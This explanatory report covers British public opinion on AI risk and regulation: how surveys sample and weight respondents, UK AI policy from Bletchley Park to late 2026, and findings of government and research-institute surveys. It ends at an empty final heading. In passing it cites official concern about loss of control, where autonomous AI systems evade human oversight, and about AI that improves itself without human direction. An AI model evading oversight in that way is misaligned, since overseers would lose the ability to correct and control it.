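# British public opinion on AI risk and regulation

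## Who surveys the British public about AI, and what has the government done since 2023?

Surveys of what British adults think about the dangers and regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) go back at least to 2017, when the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, published an Ipsos MORI study of public views of machine learning. In 2021 the government started a tracker, a survey that repeats the same questions at intervals to measure change. Surveys multiplied after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and again after the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Some surveys ask about everyday uses of AI in hospitals, policing or hiring. Others ask about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, made by a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

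Survey results often seem to conflict. Differences in who paid for the survey, how the pollster found respondents, and what was happening in politics that month explain much of this.

### Who asks the questions

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an official advisory body, first published the government's tracker survey, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) later took over publishing it. The Office for National Statistics has also asked about AI in its regular survey of adults. Government surveys are large and come with full technical notes, but months can pass between the interviews and publication. Their questions also reflect departments' interest in whether people will accept new uses of data.

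Research institutes go into more depth. The main examples are two surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that studies the social effects of data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The questionnaires cover specific technologies one at a time, such as facial recognition or software that assesses benefit claims, on the theory that people understand "AI" in too many different ways.

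Polling companies such as YouGov and Ipsos also ask questions of their own, partly as a public service and partly as advertising. They can put a question to a couple of thousand people, publish the answer within a day or two of a news story, and repeat the question for years at little cost. Because these polls are done quickly, respondents may get only one sentence about a subject they have never considered.

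Other polls are commissioned by an outside organisation, such as a campaign group, company, trade body or newspaper. ControlAI, which campaigns for binding limits on the most powerful AI systems, has commissioned several from YouGov, and groups on both sides of the copyright debate have also commissioned polls. The pollster uses the same respondents and statistical methods as for any other client, but the client usually has a say in the questions and decides whether to publish the results. Once a client makes a result public, members of the British Polling Council, the industry's self-regulatory body, must publish the full wording and tables. No rule requires a client to publish a poll whose results it dislikes. A commissioned poll from a reputable company is therefore normally a fair count of the answers to the question it asked. The remaining doubts are about the question itself and about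 any results the client may not have published.

### Random samples and volunteer panels

In a probability sample, the survey organisation picks people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. In Britain this is usually the Royal Mail's file of postal addresses. Because everyone on the list has a known chance of selection, a statistician can calculate how far chance might have shifted the result. This method is slow and expensive because the organisation has to keep contacting people who are reluctant to take part.

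The Ada Lovelace and Turing survey of 2024 used a cheaper method, which the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) describes in *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* NatCen keeps a standing panel of people whom it first reached through random surveys such as British Social Attitudes. Between 25 October and 24 November 2024 it invited 5,650 of them to take part, and 3,513 did, 3,291 online and 222 by telephone. The telephone interviews make up only 6% of the total, but they matter a lot in a survey about technology because they include people who would not or could not fill in a web form.

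NatCen reports a response rate of 62%, which is the share of invited panel members who answered. Those members had already agreed to take part in the original survey and then to join the panel. If, for example, 40% of the people drawn for the original survey took part and half of those joined the panel, a 62% response would amount to about 12% of the people first drawn. A probability panel has the advantage that people cannot volunteer for it, but refusals can still distort its results.

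Most British polling on AI uses opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take online surveys, typically for small rewards. The pollster selects from them a sample that resembles the adult population in age, sex, region, education and past vote. Nobody knows how likely any given adult was to join the panel, so the mathematics of random sampling does not strictly apply. The pollster instead assumes that panel members think much like people of similar backgrounds who haven't joined.

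Elections test that assumption for voting every few years, but nothing comparable tests it for opinions about AI. The assumption is a particular worry in AI surveys because people who fill in web surveys for pleasure or pocket money are probably more comfortable with technology than people who never would.

### What weighting can and cannot repair

No sample matches the country exactly, so pollsters weight the responses, counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. In an invented example, half of a poll's respondents have degrees, but only 35% of adults do. Each graduate gets a weight of 0.7 (35 divided by 50) and everyone else a weight of 1.3 (65 divided by 50). If 50% of the graduates and 70% of the others back a proposal, support is 60% before weighting and 63% after.

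Weighting corrects only for traits that the pollster has measured and that have reliable population figures. If the graduates on the panel are keener on gadgets than graduates elsewhere, the weight of 0.7 reduces their share of the sample but doesn't correct for their keenness. Weighting also makes the result somewhat less precise, because it depends more heavily on fewer people. With the weights above, a sample of 2,000 gives about the same precision as an unweighted sample of 1,835.

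Surveys also differ in the population they are meant to represent. Many commercial polls cover only Great Britain (England, Scotland and Wales), largely because Northern Ireland has its own party system and pollsters built their samples for election work. NatCen weighted its 2024 survey to adults across the UK, which includes Northern Ireland. Northern Ireland has a little under 3% of the UK's people, so even a 20-point difference between opinion there and in the rest of the country would move the national figure by roughly half a point. This difference in coverage therefore hardly ever explains a gap between two polls. But a poll of Great Britain provides no evidence about opinion in Northern Ireland, and a UK sample of 2,000 includes fewer than 60 people from there, too few to report separately. Some surveys also start at age 16 and others at 18.

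### Margin of error, worked through

The margin of error measures how far a result might be from the true figure because of chance in who was sampled. For a random sample, the usual formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving a particular answer and n is the number of people asked. Multiplying by 1.96 makes the margin wide enough to include the true figure in about 95 samples out of 100.

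With a sample of 2,000 and a result of 50%, the margin of error is 2.2 points either way, so the true figure is probably between about 48% and 52%. The margin is widest at 50% and narrows towards 0% and 100%. It is 1.3 points for an answer that 10% of people give.

If 400 of the 2,000 respondents voted for a given party, the margin of error for a result among them is 4.9 points, more than double the margin for the full sample. A comparison with 400 voters of another party is even less precise, because both figures have sampling error. The margin for the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, or 6.9 points. A headline five-point gap between two parties' supporters in how many are worried about AI may therefore be due to sampling error alone.

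The same rule applies to changes over time. Suppose a tracking poll finds concern at 50% in one round and 53% in the next, with 2,000 new respondents each time. The margin of error on the change is 3.1 points, so the three-point rise could be chance, but a four-point rise probably would not be.

| People asked | Margin on one result near 50% | Margin on a change between two waves of that size |
|---|---|---|
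| 4,000 | 1.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 2,000 | 2.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 4.4 points |
| 400 | 4.9 points | 6.9 points |
| 200 | 6.9 points | 9.8 points |

These are minimum figures. They leave out the error added by weighting and don't account for bias in who joined the panel or how the question was worded. In 2018 the British Polling Council reviewed the record of polls at recent general elections and told its members to warn readers that a party's real support had a nine in ten chance of lying within four points of a poll's estimate. The textbook formula gives a range of about two points for a sample of 2,000, so the error in practice was about twice what the formula allows, even on voting, the subject pollsters know best.

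If a poll understates public concern about AI by two points in every wave, the error does not affect the measured change between waves. This is a reason to trust a tracker's direction more than its exact percentages, provided that the pollster has not changed the question, the panel or the weights between waves.

### From Bletchley Park to Downing Street's third occupant

Britain had no law on frontier AI in 2023 and still had none in the first week of December 2026. In that time it had three prime ministers, and the body that tests frontier models changed its name and moved to a different department.

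Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister until July 2024, created DSIT in February 2023. A white paper the next month left AI to existing regulators, who would apply common principles without new legislation. On 1 and 2 November 2023, Sunak hosted the Bletchley Park summit, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. He also launched the AI Safety Institute there, a government body to test frontier models. Leading companies agreed to let governments test models before release, but the agreement was voluntary, and the institute has depended on their goodwill since.

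Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won, and Keir Starmer became prime minister. The King's Speech of 17 July, which set out the new government's legislative programme, said that ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation, but it listed no AI bill. The government did not introduce one in Starmer's two years in office.

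The government shifted its emphasis to growth. On 13 January 2025 it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, in which the technology investor Matt Clifford made 50 recommendations on computing power, data and the use of AI in public services. Ministers took up all of them. In the second week of February, Britain and the United States declined to sign the closing declaration of an AI summit in Paris. On 14 February the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI). The new name signalled that it would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, and move away from bias and free speech. Polls from before that date use the old name.

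Starmer resigned on 22 June 2026. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), written before his successor took over, described a strained relationship with Washington, which had temporarily limited access to the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, apparently at the sole discretion of the White House. This was uncomfortable for Britain, which had no frontier developer headquartered at home. Access was also AISI's chief asset. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, noted that AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models.

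Andy Burnham, the former mayor of Greater Manchester, took office in the week of 20 July and within days abolished DSIT, the department that had published the government's tracker of attitudes to AI. According to the government's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, and a new AI Taskforce was set up to serve the prime minister. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and online safety went to the culture department. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gained the right to attend Cabinet. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) found it unclear how much Narayan would oversee day to day, and thought Burnham might have spread AI policy so thinly that nobody could grasp it.

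### The autumn of 2026

Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that by September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that on 8 October the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go, or even which risks they should address.

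Four days later, the government announced a package of security measures. In a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) set out an urgent extension of a programme that uses frontier AI to find weaknesses in government software. Two pilots had dealt with 1,352 weaknesses across 18 departments. Officials would draw up plans for incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, cause serious harm. AISI had begun testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after weeks of talks with the companies and the US government to "retain access". Ministers would also consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to cover what the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) called loss of control, where autonomous systems evade human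 oversight.

The package did not require developers to submit models for testing. The minister's tone was tougher than the measures. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London the same day.

The cyber bill, whose main purpose is to protect essential services such as hospitals and water supply, then became the closest thing to an AI law in Parliament. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described a government amendment of 19 October as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and said the detail would follow in secondary legislation. Smith (2026) read a new government clause far more broadly in a critical comment piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. On that reading, if an energy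 company used an AI model, the model's developer, anywhere in the world, could count as a critical supplier and face inspection, compulsory testing and sanctions. Much depends on the secondary legislation. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November. At the end of the month the government was still promising to pass the bill.

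A committee of MPs had meanwhile argued for going further. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, listed ten gaps in the country's defences, including the lack of statutory powers to demand access to a model and the lack of any power to halt a release. The committee wrote that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee it would see new models in time.

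Prime Minister Burnham responded on 30 November, warning in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that AI that improves itself without human direction would be a "dangerous tipping point". Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the prime minister, and pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI and for cyber defences. The main proposal was a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, for which Britain would seek agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that a dedicated domestic law would come after international agreement.

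On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and argued against such a law. He told the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing one and watching the risks go away, as reported in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026). *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, because Britain might lose access to the frontier models. Officials similarly feared that a new regulator might put AISI's early access to American systems at risk. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

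There is a little evidence on the size of that danger. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the European Union. Smith takes this as proof that regulation already reduces Britain's access to models. But the UK had no frontier AI law, so other rules or commercial choices must explain its 7%, and the EU's figure was only four percentage points higher despite its comprehensive AI Act.

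## What have the government's own surveys found?

The government's main record of public attitudes to AI is the Public Attitudes to Data and AI tracker, which the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) launched in late 2021. It has run four times, most recently in the summer of 2024. For each wave, the research company Savanta interviewed more than 4,000 UK adults online, recruited through Cint, a supplier of survey respondents. The tracker therefore has the usual weaknesses of an opt-in panel.

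| Wave | Online interviews | Online fieldwork | Telephone interviews | Main changes in method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,257 | November to December 2021 | 200 | First wave |
| 2 | 4,320 | June to July 2022 | 200 | Telephone sample weighted for the first time, with new entry questions |
| 3 | 4,225 | August 2023 | 209 | New questions on chatbots and AI risks, updated weights |
| 4 | 4,947 | July to August 2024 | 200 | Extra interviews in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, updated weights, new grouping of scores |

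Later reports give 4,250 for the first wave, probably because CDEI dropped seven interviews that recorded an age of 100.

Savanta also telephoned about 200 people with poor digital skills in each wave. From the second wave on, people qualified if at least three of five statements applied to them, such as that they tend not to use email or that they find smartphones difficult. Many of these people have internet access. In the first wave, 47% of the telephone group went online every day and 18% never did. That group had an average age of 71 and was entirely white, and CDEI did not weight it. CDEI weighted the later groups to match the digitally excluded people in a Financial Conduct Authority survey, so the first wave's telephone results are not comparable with those from later waves.

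The headline percentages cover only the online sample, not the telephone group. This probably makes only a modest difference. In 2024, 17% of the telephone group expected AI to have a positive effect on them personally, compared with 39% of the online sample. If people like those in the telephone group made up a tenth of adults, including them would lower the national figure to about 37%.

### Before ChatGPT

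The first wave of CDEI's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey* (2022) took place almost a year before the release of ChatGPT. In it, 90% of people had heard of AI and 63% thought they could explain it at least partly. Some of them probably overstated their understanding. CDEI had included an invented term, "neural turbines", in a list of technical words, and people who were confident online were more likely than others to claim to understand it.

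When asked for one word that best represented their feelings about AI, many people wrote "robots", "computers" or "future", and many others wrote "worry" or "scary". In this wave, CDEI asked about AI's effect on particular groups, and more people expected AI to harm minorities than to help them. CDEI did not report a score for society as a whole.

CDEI also asked how comfortable people were with AI supporting various decisions. It told them to imagine that a human would interpret the AI's recommendation and that its makers had tried to reduce the risk of unfairness. Even with these assurances, 55% were uncomfortable with AI helping to decide which prisoners should leave prison early, and 38% were comfortable. For internet search engines, where AI was already standard, 32% were uncomfortable.

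Awareness had not grown by the summer of 2022. In the second wave, CDEI's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2022), 89% had heard of AI, and the share who could explain it at least partly had fallen to 56%. Respondents in this wave were the first to score AI's overall effect on society, from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). Most (58%) gave a score from 4 to 7, while 21% gave a score that CDEI counted as negative (0 to 3) and 16% gave one it counted as positive (8 to 10).

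People who could explain AI were more likely than others to expect it to make daily tasks easier and improve healthcare, after CDEI controlled for age, sex and other traits. They were less likely to expect it to improve job opportunities or make society fairer. Only 2% of respondents chose the use of data and AI as one of the most important issues facing the country, while 57% chose the economy.

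### The turn in 2023

In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, 34% of people in the third wave of CDEI's *Public attitudes to data and AI* used chatbots at least once a month in their personal lives, and 66% could explain AI at least partly. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society had risen from 21% to 25%, a larger change than sampling error would normally produce. The share expecting AI to harm job opportunities for people like them rose from 34% to 43%, and the share expecting it to improve healthcare fell from 57% to 51%.

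CDEI reported that the public was becoming more pessimistic as its understanding and experience of AI grew. The two trends coincided, but CDEI's own analysis makes it doubtful that one caused the other. People who could not explain AI had half the odds of expecting it to have a positive effect on society, compared with those who could. If learning about AI made people pessimistic, those who could explain it should have been less optimistic, although enthusiasts may also be more likely to learn about it. The year's news is a more likely cause. CDEI thought that publicity about existential risk in the months before the survey had probably influenced people's answers about the dangers of AI.

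Those answers came from a new question, which told people that some had suggested AI might pose risks to society, then asked them to pick up to three of the greatest from a list. People most often chose the loss of jobs (45%). They also chose the loss of human creativity and problem-solving skills (35%), humans losing control over AI (34%), the use of AI for cybercrime and terrorism (23%), and bias leading to unfair outcomes (14%).

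Respondents could choose no more than three risks, so someone who worried about five had to leave out two, and more than 34% may have had some concern about losing control of AI. But they were choosing from a list, and some would not have thought of this risk without it.

CDEI also ran an experiment in which it showed each person five pairs of imaginary uses of AI and asked which of each pair they preferred. The uses varied in their purpose, benefits and risks. Half the sample saw each risk alone, and the other half saw it with a safeguard, such as a promise to keep personal information secure. Purpose accounted for more than 60% of people's choices and risk for about 24%. People were more likely to choose a use if it detected cancer and less likely if it marked homework. The safeguards weakened the effect of most risks, including the theft of personal information, which had put people off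 most. This is some evidence that people respond to rules on AI, though CDEI described the safeguards as if they would work.

### New bands in 2024

By the fourth wave, CDEI had become a unit inside DSIT. In DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), 43% of people expected AI to have a positive effect on society, compared with 14% the year before. Most, and possibly all, of this increase came from a change in how the researchers grouped the scores, which DSIT explained in a footnote. DSIT now counted scores from 6 to 10 as positive and from 0 to 4 as negative, leaving only 5 as neutral. A score of 7, for example, had counted as neutral the year before but now counted as positive. The negative share also rose, from 25% to 33%, partly because it now included people who answered 4.

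The new bands are fairer because the old ones counted four scores as negative and only three as positive, which helps to explain why pessimists had outnumbered optimists. With even bands, optimists led by ten points in 2024. But DSIT's report did not regroup the earlier online results, so it cannot show whether the public had become more hopeful since 2023.

People were a little less hopeful about AI's effect on themselves, with 39% expecting a positive effect and 29% a negative one. DSIT had not asked this question before. The telephone group was much more pessimistic, with 17% expecting a positive effect and 51% a negative one. Only 77 people in that group answered, so the margin of error is about 11 points, but the gap is much too wide to be due to chance.

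Answers to the one-word question were more negative than the scores. "Scary" was again the most common answer, and its share of valid answers rose from about 9% in 2022 to 12% in 2023 and 14% in 2024. "Robot" fell from 7% to 3% over the two years. Mentions of "Good" rose from 53 in 2023 to 116 in 2024. These figures are approximate because the researchers may not have grouped similar words in the same way each time.

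*DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'* (Trendall, 2024) led with the more negative findings, as did DSIT's own summary. But people often feel both fear and optimism about AI. In 2023, "scary" was the most common word for AI even among people who expected it to be good for society, closely followed by "interest" and "future".

DSIT may also have read too much into the answers to its question about regulation. It asked people to choose the three areas where governments most need to manage AI carefully. Healthcare (29%), the military (26%) and banking (25%) came top in 2024. The figures for healthcare, the police and social care had fallen since 2022, and DSIT suggested that confidence in how these services govern AI might be growing. But even someone who wanted strict rules everywhere could pick only three areas, so one area can lose support simply because another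 gains it. DSIT had also added the tax system to the list.

### The repeated questions side by side

All the figures below come from the online samples. A dash means that the reports give no comparable figure.

| Question | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Change in wording or method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has heard of AI | 90% | 89% | 95% | 96% | None |
| Can explain AI at least partly | 63% | 56% | 66% | 71% | None |
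| Expects a positive effect on society | – | 16% | 14% | 43% | New bands in 2024 |
| Expects a negative effect on society | – | 21% | 25% | 33% | New bands in 2024 |
| Expects AI to improve healthcare | – | 57% | 51% | 52% | None |
| Expects AI to harm job opportunities for people like them | – | 34% | 43% | 40% | None |
| Uses chatbots at least monthly in personal life | – | – | 34% | 40% | None |
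| Trusts the NHS to act in their best interest | 89% | 89% | 85% | 85% | None |
| Trusts the Government to act in their best interest | 40% | 33% | 31% | 38% | None |
| Agrees that collecting and analysing data is good for society | 40% | 39% | 44% | 44% | None |
| Names insecure or stolen data as a greatest risk of data use | 25% | 28% | 57% | 57% | One choice until 2022, up to three from 2023 |

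The rows on healthcare and jobs are the best guide to the trend in attitudes to AI. In both, opinion worsened between 2022 and 2023 and then roughly levelled off. In the last row, concern about data security appears to double in 2023 only because the question changed to let people choose more than one risk.

Trust in the Government rose by seven points in 2024, including on every question about how it handles data. Interviewing began within weeks of Labour's election victory, so the rise may reflect goodwill towards a new government more than a change in views about data. The share of people trusting regulators to use data for society's benefit rose from 51% to 56% in 2023, but CDEI had just added examples of regulators to the question and warned that this might explain the increase.

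Trust was lowest for social media companies, at 33% in 2024. That year's survey, like the first two waves, included an experiment in which people chose between pairs of imaginary arrangements for sharing personal data. The identity of the two organisations involved accounted for more than 70% of people's choices, and the safeguards for 15%. People were most attracted to arrangements that involved the NHS and most put off by those that involved a big technology company. They could not refuse to share data altogether, so the results do not show how many people would accept any of these arrangements.

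### No sign of a fifth wave

The fourth report, published on 16 December 2024, appears to be the last. DSIT had described the tracker as annual, so the next wave was due in the summer of 2025, but no report of it seems to have appeared by early December 2026. DSIT was abolished in July 2026, about a year after that wave was due, so its abolition cannot explain the missed wave.

The abolition makes a revival less certain, because either the Cabinet Office or the business department could now be responsible for a survey covering both data and AI. If either restarts the tracker, there will be no data between the summer of 2024 and the first new wave, a period when AI systems improved greatly.

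### A larger survey from random addresses

On 16 July 2026, days before its abolition, DSIT published the first results of a new Public Engagement Survey. The results are official statistics, so they must meet the government's Code of Practice for Statistics. The research company Verian carried out the survey for DSIT between November 2025 and March 2026. It wrote to 83,694 addresses drawn at random from the Royal Mail's list and invited up to four people aged 16 or over at each to take part, online or on paper. After checks, DSIT (2026) kept 30,698 responses.

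A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 0.6 points, though weighting and having some respondents from the same household make it somewhat larger. Non-response is a bigger concern, since only about 21% of the adults at those addresses replied.

The survey found that 97% of adults were aware of AI and that 59% had used generative AI (which produces text, images or other content) in the previous three months. When DSIT presented a list of risks, 74% were concerned about inaccurate information from AI, 69% about privacy and security, and 63% about job losses. Only 3% had no concerns. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), 58% rated AI's effect on society between 4 and 7, while 8% gave the lowest score and 2% the highest.

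DSIT also asked whether government legislation was needed for four purposes. Large majorities agreed on each:

| Legislation is needed to... | Strongly agree | Tend to agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make AI systems safer | 59% | 21% | 80% |
| Improve transparency about how AI systems are developed | 55% | 23% | 78% |
| Prevent AI from replacing jobs | 50% | 21% | 71% |
| Reduce bias in AI systems | 49% | 22% | 71% |

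These results are the best official evidence that the public wants laws on AI, and agreement was strikingly strong. But the statements were easy to agree with, because all four described something desirable and none mentioned a drawback, such as slower growth or the delayed release of new models. People also tend to agree with statements they are given in surveys. The results show broad support for the idea of legislation, but not which laws people would choose or what they would give up to have them.

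The survey found that far more people trusted public bodies with their data than trusted technology companies. About 73% trusted the NHS to keep personal data safe and 60% trusted government departments, compared with 35% for big technology companies and 18% for social media companies. Only 38% trusted ministers and MPs to give accurate information about science and technology, compared with 75% for university scientists.

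### Why the two surveys do not form one series

The new survey cannot stand in for the tracker's missing fifth wave because the two use different methods. The tracker surveys volunteers aged 18 and over from online panels, while the new survey draws addresses at random and includes people from age 16. Their scales for AI's effect on society begin at different numbers. People could choose any number of risks in the new survey but at most three in the tracker, so the figures for job losses (45% in 2023 and 63% in 2025–26) do not show that concern has grown.

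Both surveys asked, in nearly the same words, whether collecting and analysing data is good for society. The tracker's figure stayed between 39% and 44% across four waves, but the new survey's was 64%. A difference in method is a much more likely explanation than a 20-point shift in opinion in 18 months, given the years of near stability before it.

The direction of the gap is surprising, because people on online panels might be expected to be keener on technology than the rest of the public. The tracker's telephone group was also more positive than its online sample on this question, by 56% to 44% in 2024, which suggests panel members may have been unusually sceptical about data. But people who answer a letter from the government are probably more comfortable than average giving it information.

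### What the government has not asked

The Cabinet Office also runs a large survey on risk, but it is not designed to measure opinion on how to govern AI. The first edition, the *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2025*, explains that the survey aims to learn how people view different emergencies and prepare for them, so that officials can give better advice. The *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* surveyed 10,791 adults from online panels.

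Neither the tracker reports nor the first results of the Public Engagement Survey include a figure for how many people think AI could cause human extinction. The closest figure is from 2023, when 34% chose humans losing control over AI. DSIT repeated that question in 2024, with new options on energy use and on collecting personal data without consent, but left the results out of its main report. In a study of posts on X, which the report did include, DSIT described news outlets' posts about AI risk as often "sensational" and noted that some presented AI as a threat to humanity. This does not show how many people believed the warnings.

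The published results also don't cover who should oversee AI companies, whether companies should have to submit their models for testing, or whether a public body should be able to stop a release. The new survey's questions on legislation covered AI systems in general and did not single out the most powerful models. The tracker's question on regulation covered only where it mattered most for governments to manage AI, not whether they should.

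## Which uses of AI do Britons welcome, and which worry them?

Most of the government tracker's questions ask about AI in general. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran surveys in late 2022 and late 2024 that described particular uses of AI and asked about each. They published both as *How do people feel about AI?*, the second in 2025. Opinion in the 2024 survey varied widely by use. While 91% of people thought police use of facial recognition would be beneficial, only 36% thought the same of chatbots that offer mental health support.

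### Why ask about named uses?

One reason the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute asked about specific uses is that few people can say what AI is. Their report on the 2022 survey, *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), cited that year's government tracker, in which only 13% of people said they could explain AI fully. Someone picturing an armed robot and someone picturing a smart speaker may give opposite answers to a question about "AI" without disagreeing about either machine.

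In *How do people feel about AI?*, a 2025 talk on the two surveys, Modhvadia, one of the researchers, said that earlier surveys also tended to make people choose between calling AI helpful and calling it harmful. The institutes asked about benefit and concern separately so that people could express both. GovAI's review of opinion research, *What does the public think about AI?*, backs the focus on particular uses, as it found that support can vary widely with the task.

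Respondents read a short description of each use before giving their views, and the description probably shaped their answers when the use was unfamiliar. In 2022 only 19% had heard of AI that assesses claims for welfare benefits. Respondents read that many applications would go forward only once the computer had marked them eligible. The description of robotic care assistants included the reassurance that a human carer would be on call.

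Any overall count also depends on which uses the surveys asked about. In 2022 benefit outweighed concern for 10 of the 17 uses, but those ten included robotic vacuum cleaners and unlocking a phone with one's face. None of the uses in either survey involved AI escaping human control, so the scores don't measure how much people fear that.

### The two samples

The research company Kantar ran the first survey in November and December 2022, with 4,010 adults in Great Britain from a panel it had recruited at random. To keep the questionnaire to about 20 minutes, Kantar asked each person about nine of the 17 uses, so most uses had about 2,000 respondents. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after interviewing began, and the survey largely reflects opinion before the publicity that followed.

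The second survey, in October and November 2024, had 3,513 respondents from across the UK, drawn from NatCen's probability panel. It covered eight uses of AI. Six were repeated from 2022, and the two new ones were mental health chatbots and large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT.

In 2024 everyone answered questions on every use. Modhvadia explained that splitting the questionnaire in 2022 had made it harder to study minority groups. That year's sample included only 90 Black respondents, which left about 45 for most uses. For the 2024 survey, NatCen invited all 353 Black members of its panel, and 198 took part. It also recruited extra respondents who were Asian, had low incomes or had few digital skills, and weighted the national figures to correct for the oversampling.

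### How the net score works

Respondents rated each use from "very" to "not at all" beneficial, then rated their concern about it on a similar scale. The researchers scored "very" as 3, "fairly" or "somewhat" as 2, "not very" as 1 and "not at all" as 0, and left out people who answered "don't know". A person's net score is their benefit score minus their concern score, so it can range from −3 to +3.

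Someone who thinks driverless cars would be fairly beneficial (2) but is very concerned about them (3) has a net score of 2 − 3 = −1. The score for each use is the average net score of everyone who answered. LLMs scored 0.38 in 2024, close to the 0.4 average of five people with net scores of +3, +2, 0, −1 and −2.

A score of zero could come from a person who sees great benefit and great danger, or from one who sees neither. Many people see some benefit in a use of AI and are also concerned about it. In 2024, 91% thought facial recognition in policing was beneficial and 39% were concerned about it. Those figures add up to 130%, so at least 30% of people must have held both views. By the same arithmetic, at least 20% held both views about driverless cars.

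### Cancer scans at the top, driverless cars at the bottom

In 2022 people were most positive about AI that assesses the risk of cancer from a scan. This use had a net score of 1.58, and 88% thought it beneficial. Nearly as many people saw benefit in the use of facial recognition at borders (87%) and by police (86%).

Driverless cars (72%) and autonomous weapons (71%) caused the most concern. Concern outweighed perceived benefit for both, and also for AI that screens job applications and for targeted political and commercial advertising. Opinion on welfare assessment was almost evenly balanced, with a score of 0.04.

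Cancer detection again had the highest net score in 2024, at 1.34, and 86% thought it beneficial. Benefit also outweighed concern for AI that predicts whether someone will repay a loan. The results for the other six uses were:

| Use, 2024 | Very or fairly beneficial | Very or fairly concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 91% | 39% |
| Large language models | 63% | 47% |
| Robotic care assistants | 55% | 58% |
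| Welfare assessment | 47% | 59% |
| Driverless cars | 45% | 75% |
| Mental health chatbots | 36% | 63% |

Familiarity does not explain which uses people welcome. Almost everyone had heard of both driverless cars (93%) and facial recognition in policing (90%), yet people strongly favoured facial recognition and distrusted driverless cars.

### The benefits and worries people named

The researchers also gave people a list of possible benefits and a list of possible worries for each use, and let them tick as many as they liked. These were the most popular choices in 2024:

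| Use | Top benefit | Top worry |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer detection | Finding cancer earlier (85%) | Doctors relying on it too heavily (64%) |
| Facial recognition in policing | Finding wanted or missing people faster (89%) | Police relying on it too heavily (57%) |
| Welfare assessment | Faster decisions (52%) | Officials relying on it too heavily, and too little account of individual circumstances (60% each) |
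| Driverless cars | Easier travel for people who have difficulty driving (63%) | Unreliable cars (69%) |
| Mental health chatbots | Faster support (50%) | Isolation through loss of human contact (68%) |
| Large language models | Automating repetitive tasks (56%) | Weaker problem-solving and critical thinking (66%) |

People's views of AI in healthcare depended on the use. Nearly half (46%) thought AI would be more accurate than a doctor at predicting cancer from a scan, but only 7% thought a chatbot would be more accurate than a mental health professional at suggesting treatment. A doctor also still sees the patient after the scan, while a chatbot may replace the professional. The worry about replacing people was even stronger for robotic care assistants, with 82% concerned that patients would miss out on human contact.

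Only 7% of people had tried a mental health chatbot. That would be nearly four million adults, so the Ada Lovelace Institute's estimate of about two million looks like a mistake. Far more people (40%) had tried an LLM for at least one of the listed tasks. People with few digital skills were less likely than others to think LLMs beneficial (41%) but also less likely to be concerned about them (38%), perhaps because many had no firm view.

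Support for police facial recognition was high overall, but 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people were concerned about it, compared with 39% of the public as a whole. With 198 Black respondents, the margin of error for that group is about seven points before weighting, much smaller than the 18-point gap. More than 60% of Black people and more than 60% of Asian people worried that the technology could lead to false accusations, compared with 54% of the public.

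Welfare assessment was the least known of the eight uses, at 18%. Thirty-five percent thought it would be less accurate than welfare officers, and 23% thought it would be more accurate. Opinion on the safety of driverless cars was more evenly split, with 42% expecting them to cause more accidents than human drivers and 34% expecting fewer.

### What moved between 2022 and 2024

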